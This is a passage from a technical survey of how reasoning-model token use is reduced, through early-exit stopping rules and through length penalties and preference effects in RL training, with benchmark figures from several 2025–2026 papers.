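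*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar prediction at every token. It defines the ideal exit as the first place where a trace reaches the answer it will end with. The researchers had another reasoning model find that place in finished traces, then trained a classifier on the results. At inference time, the reasoning stops once most of the classifier's last ten predictions are that the answer has appeared. Training needs no answer key because the target is the model's own final answer, right or wrong. For the same reason, the method isn't designed to prevent harmful overthinking.

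The last kind of signal is the model's own assessment of its reasoning. In Xiang and colleagues' method, DTSR, words such as "Wait" trigger a check if at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. The model receives the question and the unfinished trace in a separate prompt and scores from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. The reasoning stops only if the score is 100. When the model scored its reasoning within the trace instead, its MATH-500 responses were 45% longer and slightly less accurate. DTSR also works on tasks with long answers, such as programming, where a quick trial answer is impractical. It cut output on these tasks by more than half, with a small loss of accuracy.

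### Savings and accuracy

The DEER and DTSR rows below come from Xiang and colleagues, who averaged results across four mathematics tests and GPQA. A higher confidence setting makes LYNX more cautious about stopping early.

| Method | Model and test | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with early exit | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | Qwen3-8B, five tests | 81.9% | 79.3% | 30% |
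| DTSR | Qwen3-8B, five tests | 81.9% | 81.0% | 32% |
| DEER | Qwen3-32B, five tests | 84.7% | 83.1% | 23% |
| DTSR | Qwen3-32B, five tests | 84.7% | 84.6% | 29% |
| LYNX at 0.80 | DeepSeek 1.5B, GSM8K | 76.0% | 76.8% | 66% |
| LYNX at 0.80 | QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 95.2% | 90.4% | 45% |
| LYNX at 0.95 | DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH-500 | 68.0% | 76.2% | 35% |
| LYNX at 0.95 | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 22% |
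| Commitment-boundary probe, quick to stop | MATH-500 | 80% | about 71% | 39% |
| Commitment-boundary probe, slow to stop | MATH-500 | 80% | about 78% | 26% |

Akgül and colleagues report that LYNX saves 40–65% of tokens on GSM8K with equal or better accuracy. This holds for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but not for QwQ-32B, which lost accuracy at every setting, from half a point for a 14% saving to about 11 points for 58%. The small model had more to gain because it sometimes failed to finish. On one problem it looped until it ran out of tokens, whereas LYNX stopped it after 2,543 tokens with the right answer.

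At the 0.80 setting, QwQ-32B used about 850 tokens per correct answer on GSM8K, down from about 1,480, but it saved only about 13,000 tokens for each correct answer lost.

Stopping the reasoning at the first sentence that the commitment-boundary probe classed as final saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of full accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, the same probe saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning, which are the safest ones to cut short, so an ordinary mix of questions might give better results.

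TERMINATOR shortened reasoning traces by 14–55% on average across tests of mathematics, science and code. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and test, no competing method beat it on both length and accuracy. However, its savings depend on how similar the test is to its training data. A version that Nagle and colleagues trained only on code raised accuracy on the science test GPQA but shortened traces by only 4%.

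### Why repeated answers are a poor signal

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (September 2026), Mo, Zhao and Geng tested the plausible assumption that a model has finished reasoning when it keeps giving the same answer. They generated complete traces from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B distilled model on MATH-500 and two mathematics competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, and replayed 3,520 stopping rules on the stored traces. The rules varied in how many recent answers they considered (from one to 30), what share of those answers had to agree, how often they checked the answer, and how early they could stop.

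Before the test, the team set three standards for stopping rules. The strictest required a rule to save at least 10% of tokens while losing no more than 1 point of accuracy. The other two allowed a loss of 2 points for a 20% saving and 3.5 points for a 30% saving. No rule met any of the standards. Among rules that saved at least 10%, the smallest loss was 2.7 points, and among those that saved at least 30%, it was 11.8 points. CertaIndex at its default setting saved 77–90% of tokens but lost 56–70 points of accuracy.

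Stopping after 12 matching answers saves 32% of tokens. Of the 2,045 traces this rule stopped, 216 (11%) stopped on an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of those, the full trace went on to the right answer, and in 45 it replaced one wrong answer with another. In only 16 did stopping early keep a right answer that the full trace would have replaced with a wrong one. Requiring 24 matching answers lowered the share of stops on a non-final answer only to 7%, and cut the token saving to 13%.

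Some imbalance is inevitable because about 93% of these traces ended correctly, so stopping early could lose many more right answers than it could gain. The count also leaves out traces that hit the token limit. If those count as failures, the number of rescued answers rises from 16 to 57, but stopping early still loses nearly three right answers for each one it gains.

The underlying problem is that a model asked for an answer partway through its reasoning has to give one, whether or not it has worked one out. On a trigonometry problem, DeepSeek's model answered 0 at 27 checks in a row, through nearly half the trace, before it reached the correct answer of −24/25. Asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, it answered "D" for more than two thirds of the trace, although the question had no lettered options. Two wordings of the request, tried at the same point, also produced different answers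 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. In a separate set of 134 stops that gave a wrong answer, which the team labelled by hand, the model had settled on that answer in only a quarter.

Agreement between separate attempts at a problem is good evidence that the answer is correct, because one attempt can expose a mistake in another. Successive answers from a single trace share most of their reasoning, so a mistake in that shared reasoning affects them all.

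DEER met all three standards on the same traces. A stronger variant of DEER lost 0.3 points and saved 28% with a confidence threshold of 0.995. At 0.95 it lost 5.9 points and saved 35%, so the range of good thresholds is narrow. The plain version gained 0.8 points on Qwen3-8B while saving 16%, but lost 4.8 points on the DeepSeek model while saving 20%.

The saving also depends on where a stopping rule checks the reasoning. With a loss of at most one point, checking confidence at regular intervals saved 13.9%, and checking it at DEER's checkpoints saved 28.3%. Checking agreement at DEER's checkpoints saved only 3.9%.

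The conclusion about agreement is slightly more negative than the data justify. Mo and colleagues gave each run of each test equal weight, including AIME runs with only six problems. Losing one correct answer in such a run lowers the overall average by 0.9 points, which is almost the entire drop allowed under the strictest standard. When they weighted every problem equally, the best agreement rule within that limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. Agreement may still be useful combined with a better signal.

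### The cost of checking

A trial answer takes only a few tokens to write, but the model needs the question and all the reasoning so far as input. If the server has cached its earlier computations, this takes almost no extra compute. Otherwise, it has to process the text again for every check, and once more to resume the reasoning.

In the problem about ages, suppose a rule checks at every point in the table and stops the model at 768 tokens. The model generates 796 tokens, made up of 768 for reasoning and 28 for trial answers, compared with 1,065 for the full reasoning and answer. Without a cache, each check also requires resending the reasoning so far, which adds 3,328 input tokens in total. If input costs a quarter as much as output, those are equivalent to 832 output tokens, bringing the total to 1,628, about 50% more than letting the model finish.

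Published savings often leave out some of the compute used to decide when to stop. Counting trial answers alone reduced the savings by four to seven percentage points for the agreement rules that Mo and colleagues examined more closely. Without a cache, rules that check at fixed intervals would reread 11 to 53 times as many tokens as the model generates in full reasoning, and DEER would reread about four times as many. Think-or-Not, another early-exit method, explores several continuations, but its reported token count includes only the visible one. When Akgül and colleagues counted them all, the method used slightly more tokens than full reasoning for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024.

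How trial answers are counted can change which stopping method saves more. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a learned rule saved 46% and a fixed budget saved 34%. When the team counted every trial answer as 48 tokens, the maximum, instead of using its actual length, the learned rule's saving fell to 24%, less than the fixed budget's.

Fewer tokens don't guarantee a faster response either. Xiang and colleagues found that DEER cut the length of Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 responses by 42% but raised the average time from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. One cause was that the software waited for every problem in a batch before checking any. Dong and colleagues' serving software didn't have this delay, and response time fell in line with the number of tokens. Even with the cache off, a rule with 14 checkpoints added only 4% to the time per token. Repeated input is therefore mainly a problem for people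 who pay for it by the token. TERMINATOR uses a classifier instead of trial answers. The classifier slowed Qwen3-8B's generation by 11%, but the average time per problem fell from 33 seconds to 14.

### Limiting the number of lost answers

A threshold that works on one test may fail on another, and an operator wants to know the risk before using it. Dong and colleagues count a question as lost when full reasoning answers it correctly and early exit does not. The operator chooses the largest acceptable share of lost questions, α, and tries each candidate rule on n calibration questions with known answers. If the rule loses k of them, the test calculates

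p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

Here p is the probability of so few losses if the rule's true loss rate were exactly α, and the rule passes if p is 0.05 or less. With α at 5%, even a rule that loses no questions needs at least 59 of them to pass, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. The operator tests rules from the most cautious to the most aggressive, stops at the first failure, and uses the passing rule that takes the least compute. With 95% confidence, that rule loses no more than 5% of questions, so accuracy falls by no more than five points.

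The guarantee assumes that later questions resemble the calibration questions. When Dong and colleagues applied rules calibrated on one test to another, losses exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 cases, and this happened with both learned rules and fixed budgets. Rules set on GSM8K stopped the reasoning far too early on MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B lost more than 21% of questions. Recalibrating on the new test brought losses back under the limit every time.

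LYNX sets its threshold by a related method, conformal prediction, which also assumes that the calibration data resemble the data the threshold is used on. Akgül and colleagues calibrated it on one set of mathematics problems and applied it everywhere, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken on other material. The guarantee also covers only a single checkpoint, and a trace may contain dozens. If each of 20 checkpoints had an independent 5% chance of a mistaken stop, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Real checkpoints are not independent, but the risk still grows with the number of checkpoints.

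An e-process deals with this accumulation and needs no calibration data. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, describe it as a series of bets. The rule starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each checkpoint that the signal will be above its own slow-moving average. Each bet multiplies the stake by

1 + λφ

where φ is the signal's distance above or below the average, between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction of the stake at risk, at most one half. If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, the bets make no profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however many checks there are. With α at 0.1, the rule stops the reasoning when the stake reaches 10. If λ and φ were both 0.5 every time, the stake would grow by a quarter at each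 checkpoint and pass 10 at the eleventh.

The theorem limits false alarms about the signal but, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it does not limit wrong answers. The signal that worked best in their tests was the number of consecutive checks with the same answer, which Mo and colleagues found unreliable. If a model answers 0 at 27 checks in a row, this signal really does rise, so the rule could stop the reasoning there without violating its guarantee, even if 0 is wrong.

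Across three models and four mathematics tests, full reasoning was right 72.6% of the time. The e-process rule was right 69.0% of the time with at most 80% of the tokens, and 56.7% with at most half. The best rule calibrated on 50 problems reached 68.3% and 54.5% under the same limits, so Lee and colleagues removed the need for calibration without losing accuracy. A second e-process can save tokens by ending attempts that seem hopeless. Training can also aim for this saving on questions with no answer.

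### When a fixed budget does as well

The simplest rule stops every trace at the same number of tokens. It needs at most one trial answer and uses no signal such as the model's confidence. Dong and colleagues compared fixed budgets with a learned rule that combines the model's confidence, the stability of its answers, the length so far and the frequency of words such as "wait". Both had to pass the same test, which limited lost questions to 5%. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. Results differed widely between tasks, as those for Qwen3-32B show.

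| Test | Saved by fixed budget | Saved by learned rule | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |

The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro because models fail 18% to 41% of its questions, depending on the model, even with full reasoning. Cutting those attempts short loses no correct answers, and a budget shortens every long one, however confident the model is. Models also fail many GPQA-Diamond questions, but they reach some of the right answers very late. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually get right, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A budget long enough for those questions saves few tokens on the rest.

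Rules based on a single signal did worse than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a very high threshold to stay within the limit, so it rarely stops the reasoning early. This seems to contradict DEER's good results, but Dong and colleagues measured confidence at 14 preset lengths instead of at natural pauses, a choice that halved the savings from confidence in Mo and colleagues' comparison. Lee and colleagues found fixed cut-offs consistently worse than their own rule across the practical range, but they tested only mathematics, where Dong and colleagues' learned rule also did best with Qwen3 models.

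The choice also depends on price and risk. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better option changed at least once as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%. When resent input cost a quarter of the output price, the fixed budget beat the learned rule with 14 checkpoints in every case.

On mathematics, training a model to reason less saved more tokens than stopping its reasoning early. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink, a version of DeepSeek's 7B distilled model trained with reinforcement learning to skip reasoning on easy problems. On MATH-500, it used 56% fewer tokens than the original model and was about one percentage point more accurate, while the best early-exit rule saved 25% and lost two points of accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved 20% of tokens, compared with 28% for the fixed budget, and wrongly answered 9.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

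## How rewards for correctness and brevity set reasoning length

Correctness-reward training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise token use, so in theory it can favour reasoning that never ends. It has lengthened reasoning in some experiments and shortened it in others, and the limit on response length during training probably explains much of the difference. Developers can also add a length penalty to the reward. One such method cut a model's tokens on a hard mathematics competition by 40% and raised its accuracy, with no alignment goal in the reward. To count as an efficiency gain, alignment training needs to save tokens beyond what these methods already save.

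### A theorem about rewards for correctness alone

Zhai and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of steps towards an answer that requires K successful advances. At each step the model can try to advance, which works with probability p. It can also idle, for example by rechecking or rephrasing, or it can stop and answer. The reward R is 1 if the model made at least K successful advances before stopping, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

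E[R] − λ · E[T]

where E stands for the average, T is the number of steps and λ is the charge per step. With a reward for correctness alone, λ is 0. The theorem is that no way of choosing steps is then optimal if its expected number of steps is finite.

Suppose a model needs one successful attempt to solve a problem, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the model cannot tell whether an attempt has worked. Five attempts give a 96.9% chance of solving the problem and ten give 99.9%. Every further attempt adds a little, so without a penalty for length the model should never stop. With a penalty of 0.01 per attempt, it should stop after six. The sixth attempt adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of success, which outweighs the penalty, but the seventh adds only 0.8, which does not.

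This result holds only if the model can't detect whether it has succeeded, because in the proof the number of attempts is independent of whether they worked. A model that could detect success would continue until it had K advances and then stop. It would always succeed, after K/p attempts on average (two in the example), so a finite number of steps would be optimal. The strategy that Zhai and colleagues construct to beat any finite one is of this kind, because it extends the reasoning only while the model is short of K advances. Real models fall between these two cases, and better calibration would bring them closer to detecting success reliably.

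A second assumption is that later steps never undo earlier progress, but in harmful overthinking they do.

Even if both objections hold, they leave room for the weaker conclusion that a reward for correctness alone does not train a model to remove idle steps after the answer. This can explain why redundancy persists, but not how it starts. Zhai and colleagues extend the argument to distilled models, which learn to imitate the traces of a model trained this way. They propose three remedies: a length penalty, a token budget that grows with difficulty, or a reward for each verified step of progress.

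### Token limits during training

The theorem assumes that reasoning has no length limit, but every training run limits the length of a response. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns no reward. The limit therefore acts as a length penalty on the longest responses, even if the developer says the reward depends only on correctness.

Three papers used plain GRPO, with a reward for correctness alone, as a baseline for their own methods. The token limit was 16,384 in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), 8,192 in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and 6,144 in *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Test settings differ between sources, so only the change within each row is informative.

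| Model and test | Limit in training | Average tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 16,384 | 13,213 and 11,079 | 52.4% and 57.1% | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 16,384 | 3,994 and 5,006 | 92.1% and 92.1% | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 6,628 and 4,856 | 43.8% and 39.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
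| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 8,192 | 2,488 and 1,347 | 84.7% and 82.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 6,144 | 12,968 and 9,335 | 46.5% and 48.9% | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 6,144 | 4,834 and 2,962 | 90.2% and 91.5% | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 8,192 | 1,684 and 641 | 44.6% and 72.2% | Zhou and colleagues |

With the loosest limit, plain GRPO made DeepSeek's MATH-500 responses 25% longer and no more accurate, as the theorem would lead us to expect. On AIME, where many traces would have hit that limit, responses got shorter. With the limit at 8,192, the same model's MATH-500 responses shrank by 46% and lost some accuracy. This pattern suggests that the limit determines whether responses get longer or shorter, but doesn't prove it, because Li and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps and Zhou and colleagues for 60, on different problems.

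The limit is a less convincing explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This model did not write long reasoning traces before training, and its average response was far below 8,192 tokens. Plain GRPO still shortened its responses by 62% while accuracy rose by almost 28 points. Perhaps its wrong responses were often long and rambling, in which case a reward for correctness would favour short responses even without a length penalty.

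GRPO's formula also affects length. It usually averages the update for each response over that response's tokens, so it reinforces each token of a correct 1,000-token answer ten times as strongly as each token of a correct 10,000-token one. This encourages short correct answers. It also penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long, which weakens the discouragement of long wrong answers.

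### Additive and multiplicative penalties

Most length penalties add a term to the reward:

R + λS

Here R is the reward for the task, S is a score that falls as the response gets longer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A multiplicative penalty scales the reward instead:

R · S

Li and colleagues use the multiplicative form in their method, GR³, with

S = 1 / (1 + α · length / mean length)

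The mean is over all responses to the same prompt, so a hard problem that needs long responses gets a longer allowance. α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model answers a problem twice, correctly in 9,000 tokens and incorrectly in 1,000, so the mean length is 5,000. For the additive penalty, let S be the negative of a response's length divided by the mean length, which gives −1.8 for the correct response and −0.2 for the incorrect one.

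| Reward | Right, 9,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 1 | 0 |
| Additive, λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Additive, λ = 0.7 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Multiplicative, α = 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |

With λ at 0.7, the wrong response scores higher. GRPO's scaling turns any two unequal scores into +1 and −1, so training favours the wrong response as strongly as it would have favoured the right one if that had scored higher. An additive penalty would also favour a short "I don't know" over a long failed attempt. Under the multiplicative penalty, a wrong response scores 0 however short it is, so it can't outscore a right one.

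Reducing λ does not fully solve the problem. If every response to a prompt is wrong, their scores differ only because of length, and λ cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. An additive penalty therefore pushes the model toward shorter wrong responses just as strongly when λ is tiny as when it is large. The multiplicative penalty gives all of these responses 0, so the model learns nothing from them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an additive penalty lowered the task reward at every λ they tried.

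Some developers avoid this by applying an additive penalty only to right answers. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this is equivalent to a multiplicative penalty. The multiplicative form is more useful when rewards vary by degree, as reward model scores do in RLHF.

### What GR³ achieved

Li and colleagues chose α through a short trial at the start of training, looking for the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length would almost always still score at least the group's average. For mathematics, this was 0.33. They also discarded groups in which every response got the top reward, because only length would distinguish the responses.

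The table gives results for DeepSeek's 7B distilled model. DLER is another method that trains the same model for brevity. Tokens per correct answer are calculated from the other figures.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.4% | 13,213 | about 25,200 | 92.1% | 3,994 | about 4,300 |
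| Plain GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | about 19,400 | 92.1% | 5,006 | about 5,400 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | about 13,200 | 94.0% | 1,764 | about 1,900 |
| DLER | 49.5% | 3,272 | about 6,600 | 93.2% | 1,650 | about 1,800 |

On AIME 2024, GR³ cut the starting model's average response from 13,213 tokens to 7,923 while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, compared with 57.1% for plain GRPO. The penalty accounts for only part of this 40% reduction, because plain GRPO also shortened responses on this test. GR³ used 28% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on AIME 2024 and 65% fewer on MATH-500.

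The accuracy gain is less certain than the reduction in tokens. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so GR³'s three-point lead over plain GRPO is about one problem, although the scores average 32 attempts at each. GR³ also led on the other three mathematics tests at this model size. On two programming tests, it scored less than a point lower than GRPO while using 32% and 56% fewer tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter traces concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. Shorter traces would also reach the length limit less often during training, so more attempts would finish and earn a reward.

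DLER used half as many tokens per correct answer as GR³ on AIME 2024, but its accuracy was about ten percentage points lower. On MATH-500, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy and length.

### Penalties that backfire

Even a length penalty that applies only to correct answers can lower accuracy. Arora and Zanette's version, which Li and colleagues tested on DeepSeek's 1.5B model, measures length in standard deviations from the average for the prompt. On easy problems all the responses have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens incur a large penalty. With the penalty weight λ at 0.2, MATH-500 accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO. Reducing λ to 0.01 raised accuracy only to 76.0%, probably because λ cancels out when every response is correct.

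In one example, the model had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees around the origin. It wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. On AIME 2024, it still averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The penalty removed reasoning mainly from problems that needed little of it.

He and colleagues found a different failure with a simpler reward. It gives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. Since no response can exceed the maximum, a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. When they trained Qwen3-4B with this reward, responses at first became shorter without losing accuracy. Later in the run, the average length began to rise again, mainly because wrong responses grew longer.

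The researchers conjecture that the pressure to be brief eventually damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it produced more incoherent or degenerate text. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, a developer who stops training early may see a saving that a longer run would partly reverse. The researchers also tried rewarding length, and in the later stages the extra text seemed to consist increasingly of repeated loops.

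### The best length for accuracy

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared models that differed in how strongly, and by which method, training favoured short responses. They used three small starting models and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and gave every run from the same starting model on the same kind of task the same number of training steps. One of the methods, ALP, has the reward

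correctness − β · length · max(solve rate, 1/G)

where G is the number of attempts per problem and β is the strength of the penalty. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model always solves carries 16 times the penalty per token of a problem that it solves once.

In most comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best model trained with ALP solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens per response. The model trained without a length penalty solved 19.5% and used more than 12,000. The same pattern appeared on programming tests. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, since the version trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version.

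Longer reasoning still had a benefit. When Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem, the most frequent answer was right more often as length increased, even where the average response became less accurate. Suppose 45 of 100 responses are right and the other 55 are spread across many different wrong answers. The most frequent answer is right, but a user who asks once has a 45% chance of seeing it. Taking the most frequent of ten answers could recover some of the benefit, but would use ten times as many tokens. For a single response, the results contradict the theorem's assumption that extra steps can only help.

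He and colleagues examined the same relationship within individual questions, sampling 64 responses to each. This keeps question difficulty from skewing the comparison, a common problem because models write more on harder questions. Length clearly affected accuracy only on questions that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those, accuracy peaked when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. The model answered easy questions correctly at almost any length and usually got the hardest ones wrong.

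Their method, CARE, applies this during training. It splits the 16 responses to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The reward penalises length if the shorter half is more accurate, increases with length if the longer half is more accurate, and does not depend on length if the halves are equally accurate. Developers therefore do not have to assume that harder questions always need more tokens.

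### Rewarding useful steps

RECAP, the method of Zhou and colleagues, gives more credit to steps that later reasoning uses, whereas a penalty on total length doesn't identify which parts of a trace to remove. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each training trace and labels the links between its steps. One step may support another, give it useful context, or merely be restated by it. The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1, which flows back along these links. Support links carry the most and restatements carry none, so a step that contributes nothing to the answer gets no responsibility.

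A step can be important to the argument and still be wrong, so RECAP also measures how much each step changes the model's probability of giving the right answer. The two scores combine into a weight w, which averages about 1 across the trace's tokens. Where ordinary GRPO gives every token the same advantage A, RECAP gives the tokens in a step

[(1 − β) + βw] · A

With β at 0.3, a useless step in a successful trace gets 70% of the usual credit and a step with twice the average weight gets 130%, so training still reinforces redundant steps, but less than useful ones.

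On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP used 8–31% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on four mathematics tests and was 2.0–3.7 points more accurate. The share of steps that led nowhere fell from 20–25% to under 6%, depending on which model labelled them. On DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, which already wrote long traces, RECAP was 2.0–5.4 points more accurate than plain GRPO, but its responses were 1–16% longer.

Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the responsibility scores with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses stayed about the same length (343 tokens, compared with 352), but accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.5%. Identifying the useful steps seems to have done more to preserve accuracy than to save tokens. It also adds to the training compute, because the labelling model has to process every trace, about 131,000 over the whole run.

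### The baseline for alignment training

Most of a large saving can come from a standard part of the training method. CARE cut Qwen3-4B's average response across four tests from 11,078 tokens to 6,907 (38%), but plain GRPO under the same limit cut it to 7,767, about four fifths of that saving. Compared with plain GRPO, CARE shortened responses by 11% and raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

When a reward has several goals, it is harder to tell how much each one changed the reasoning length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about recordings. Their reward adds a score for a correct, properly formatted answer, a score for the quality of the reasoning, and a length penalty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it relies on sounds that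 are really in the recording. Longer traces tend to satisfy more criteria, so the quality score pushes length up while the penalty pushes it down. The trained model's reasoning length depends on the balance between the two, so it can't show whether better-grounded reasoning needs fewer tokens.

The same problem arises when a developer combines honesty or safety training with length control. Length control can improve efficiency by itself, so alignment training should be credited only with any further improvement. A fair test must compare runs with and without the alignment training, using the same length penalty, response limit and number of training steps. Suppose honesty training with a length penalty cuts tokens by 30% at equal accuracy. If the penalty alone cuts them by 25%, the honesty training has added a small saving, but if the penalty alone cuts them by 35%, the honesty training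 has made the model less efficient, even though its responses are shorter than before.

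## What preference training does to reasoning length

Preference training has shortened the reasoning of some models and lengthened that of others. In December 2025, NVIDIA reported that RLHF sharply reduced the reasoning tokens of its Nemotron-Cascade models and raised their accuracy, but made another model, Nemotron 3 Nano, reason longer until the developers added a bonus for brevity. The Nemotron-Cascade recipe also set a tight limit on response length, so the reduction doesn't show that human preferences favour short reasoning. Where developers used a preference reward without a tight limit or a bonus, responses mostly got longer.

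### How preference training lengthened chat answers

In chat models without hidden reasoning, preference training tended to make answers longer. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO lengthened responses by 10–40%. A variant that reduces the influence of length produced responses 8–38% shorter than DPO's and scored higher on two chat tests, so much of the added text was probably padding.

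Preference training can lengthen responses partly because people and judge models often take length for thoroughness, so they tend to prefer the longer response in a pair. The choice of judge also affects length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same responses for DPO, one that always prefers the larger model's response and one that lets GPT-4o choose. Training on GPT-4o's choices produced answers about 200 characters longer on average.

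The DPO loss can add to the problem because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. Suppose the preferred response has 500 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training makes every token in both 1% more likely. The gap in log-probability grows by about 3, which with β at 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the model has learned nothing about which content is better. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports a related experiment in which subsets of one preference dataset with different response lengths gave different training and test results.

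### Why hidden reasoning is different

In RLHF for a reasoning model, developers usually remove the reasoning trace and give the reward model only the question and the final answer. A bias towards long answers then affects a small part of the output. If a response has 5,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, making the answer 40% longer adds 120 tokens, about 2% of the total.

The score still affects the reasoning, because GRPO applies it to every token of the response, including those in the trace. A trace becomes more likely if the answer after it scores well. Since the reward has no length penalty, RLHF will tend to lengthen reasoning if longer traces lead to even slightly better answers, and to shorten it if long traces tend to ramble or reach the length limit.

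DPO can act on the reasoning directly, because the preferred and rejected responses may include whole traces. In the same example, 94% of the terms in the log-probability come from the trace. If preferred traces are longer than rejected ones, the length bias seen in chat models could apply fully to reasoning.

### Fewer tokens and more solved problems in Nemotron-Cascade

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a fixed sequence: supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF, then reinforcement learning on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. They had earlier tried RLHF after mathematics and programming, but moved it before them because the mathematics stage then started from a stronger model and needed fewer steps.

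The table compares the dedicated thinking models before and after RLHF. LiveCodeBench v6 consists of competitive programming problems, Arena-Hard is a chat test scored by a judge model, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions that software can check.

| Test | 8B before RLHF | 8B after | 14B before RLHF | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
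| AIME 2025 | 71.6% | 75.1% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.2% | 67.3% | 68.3% | 71.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| IFEval | 66.3% | 45.5% | 69.8% | 56.2% |

After RLHF on general chat, the 8B model solved about 48 more of the 454 problems in LiveCodeBench v6. This gain is surprising because the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming. Wang and colleagues left those subjects out because a reward model scores them less reliably than an automatic check does. In an early run that included mathematics prompts, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%.

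The token counts come from a different, unified 8B model that can answer with or without thinking. Its score on LiveCodeBench v6 rose by almost the same amount, from 56.7% to 67.2%, and it used far fewer reasoning tokens on easy, medium and hard problems. The higher accuracy alone would have reduced tokens per correct answer by 16%, and the shorter reasoning reduced them further. However, half of this model's RLHF prompts used the non-thinking mode, so the dedicated thinking model may not have saved the same amount.

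### How the scoring penalised long reasoning

The reward model in Nemotron-Cascade has 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 preference pairs. During RLHF, the training software handled each prompt as follows:

1. The model wrote eight responses of at most 12,000 tokens each.
2. If a response finished its thinking, the software removed the trace and sent the question and the final answer to the reward model.
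3. If the thinking never ended, the software sent the whole unfinished text instead.
4. The reward model usually gave unfinished text a low score, because its training data contained nothing similar.
5. GRPO compared the eight scores and made every token of the better responses more likely.

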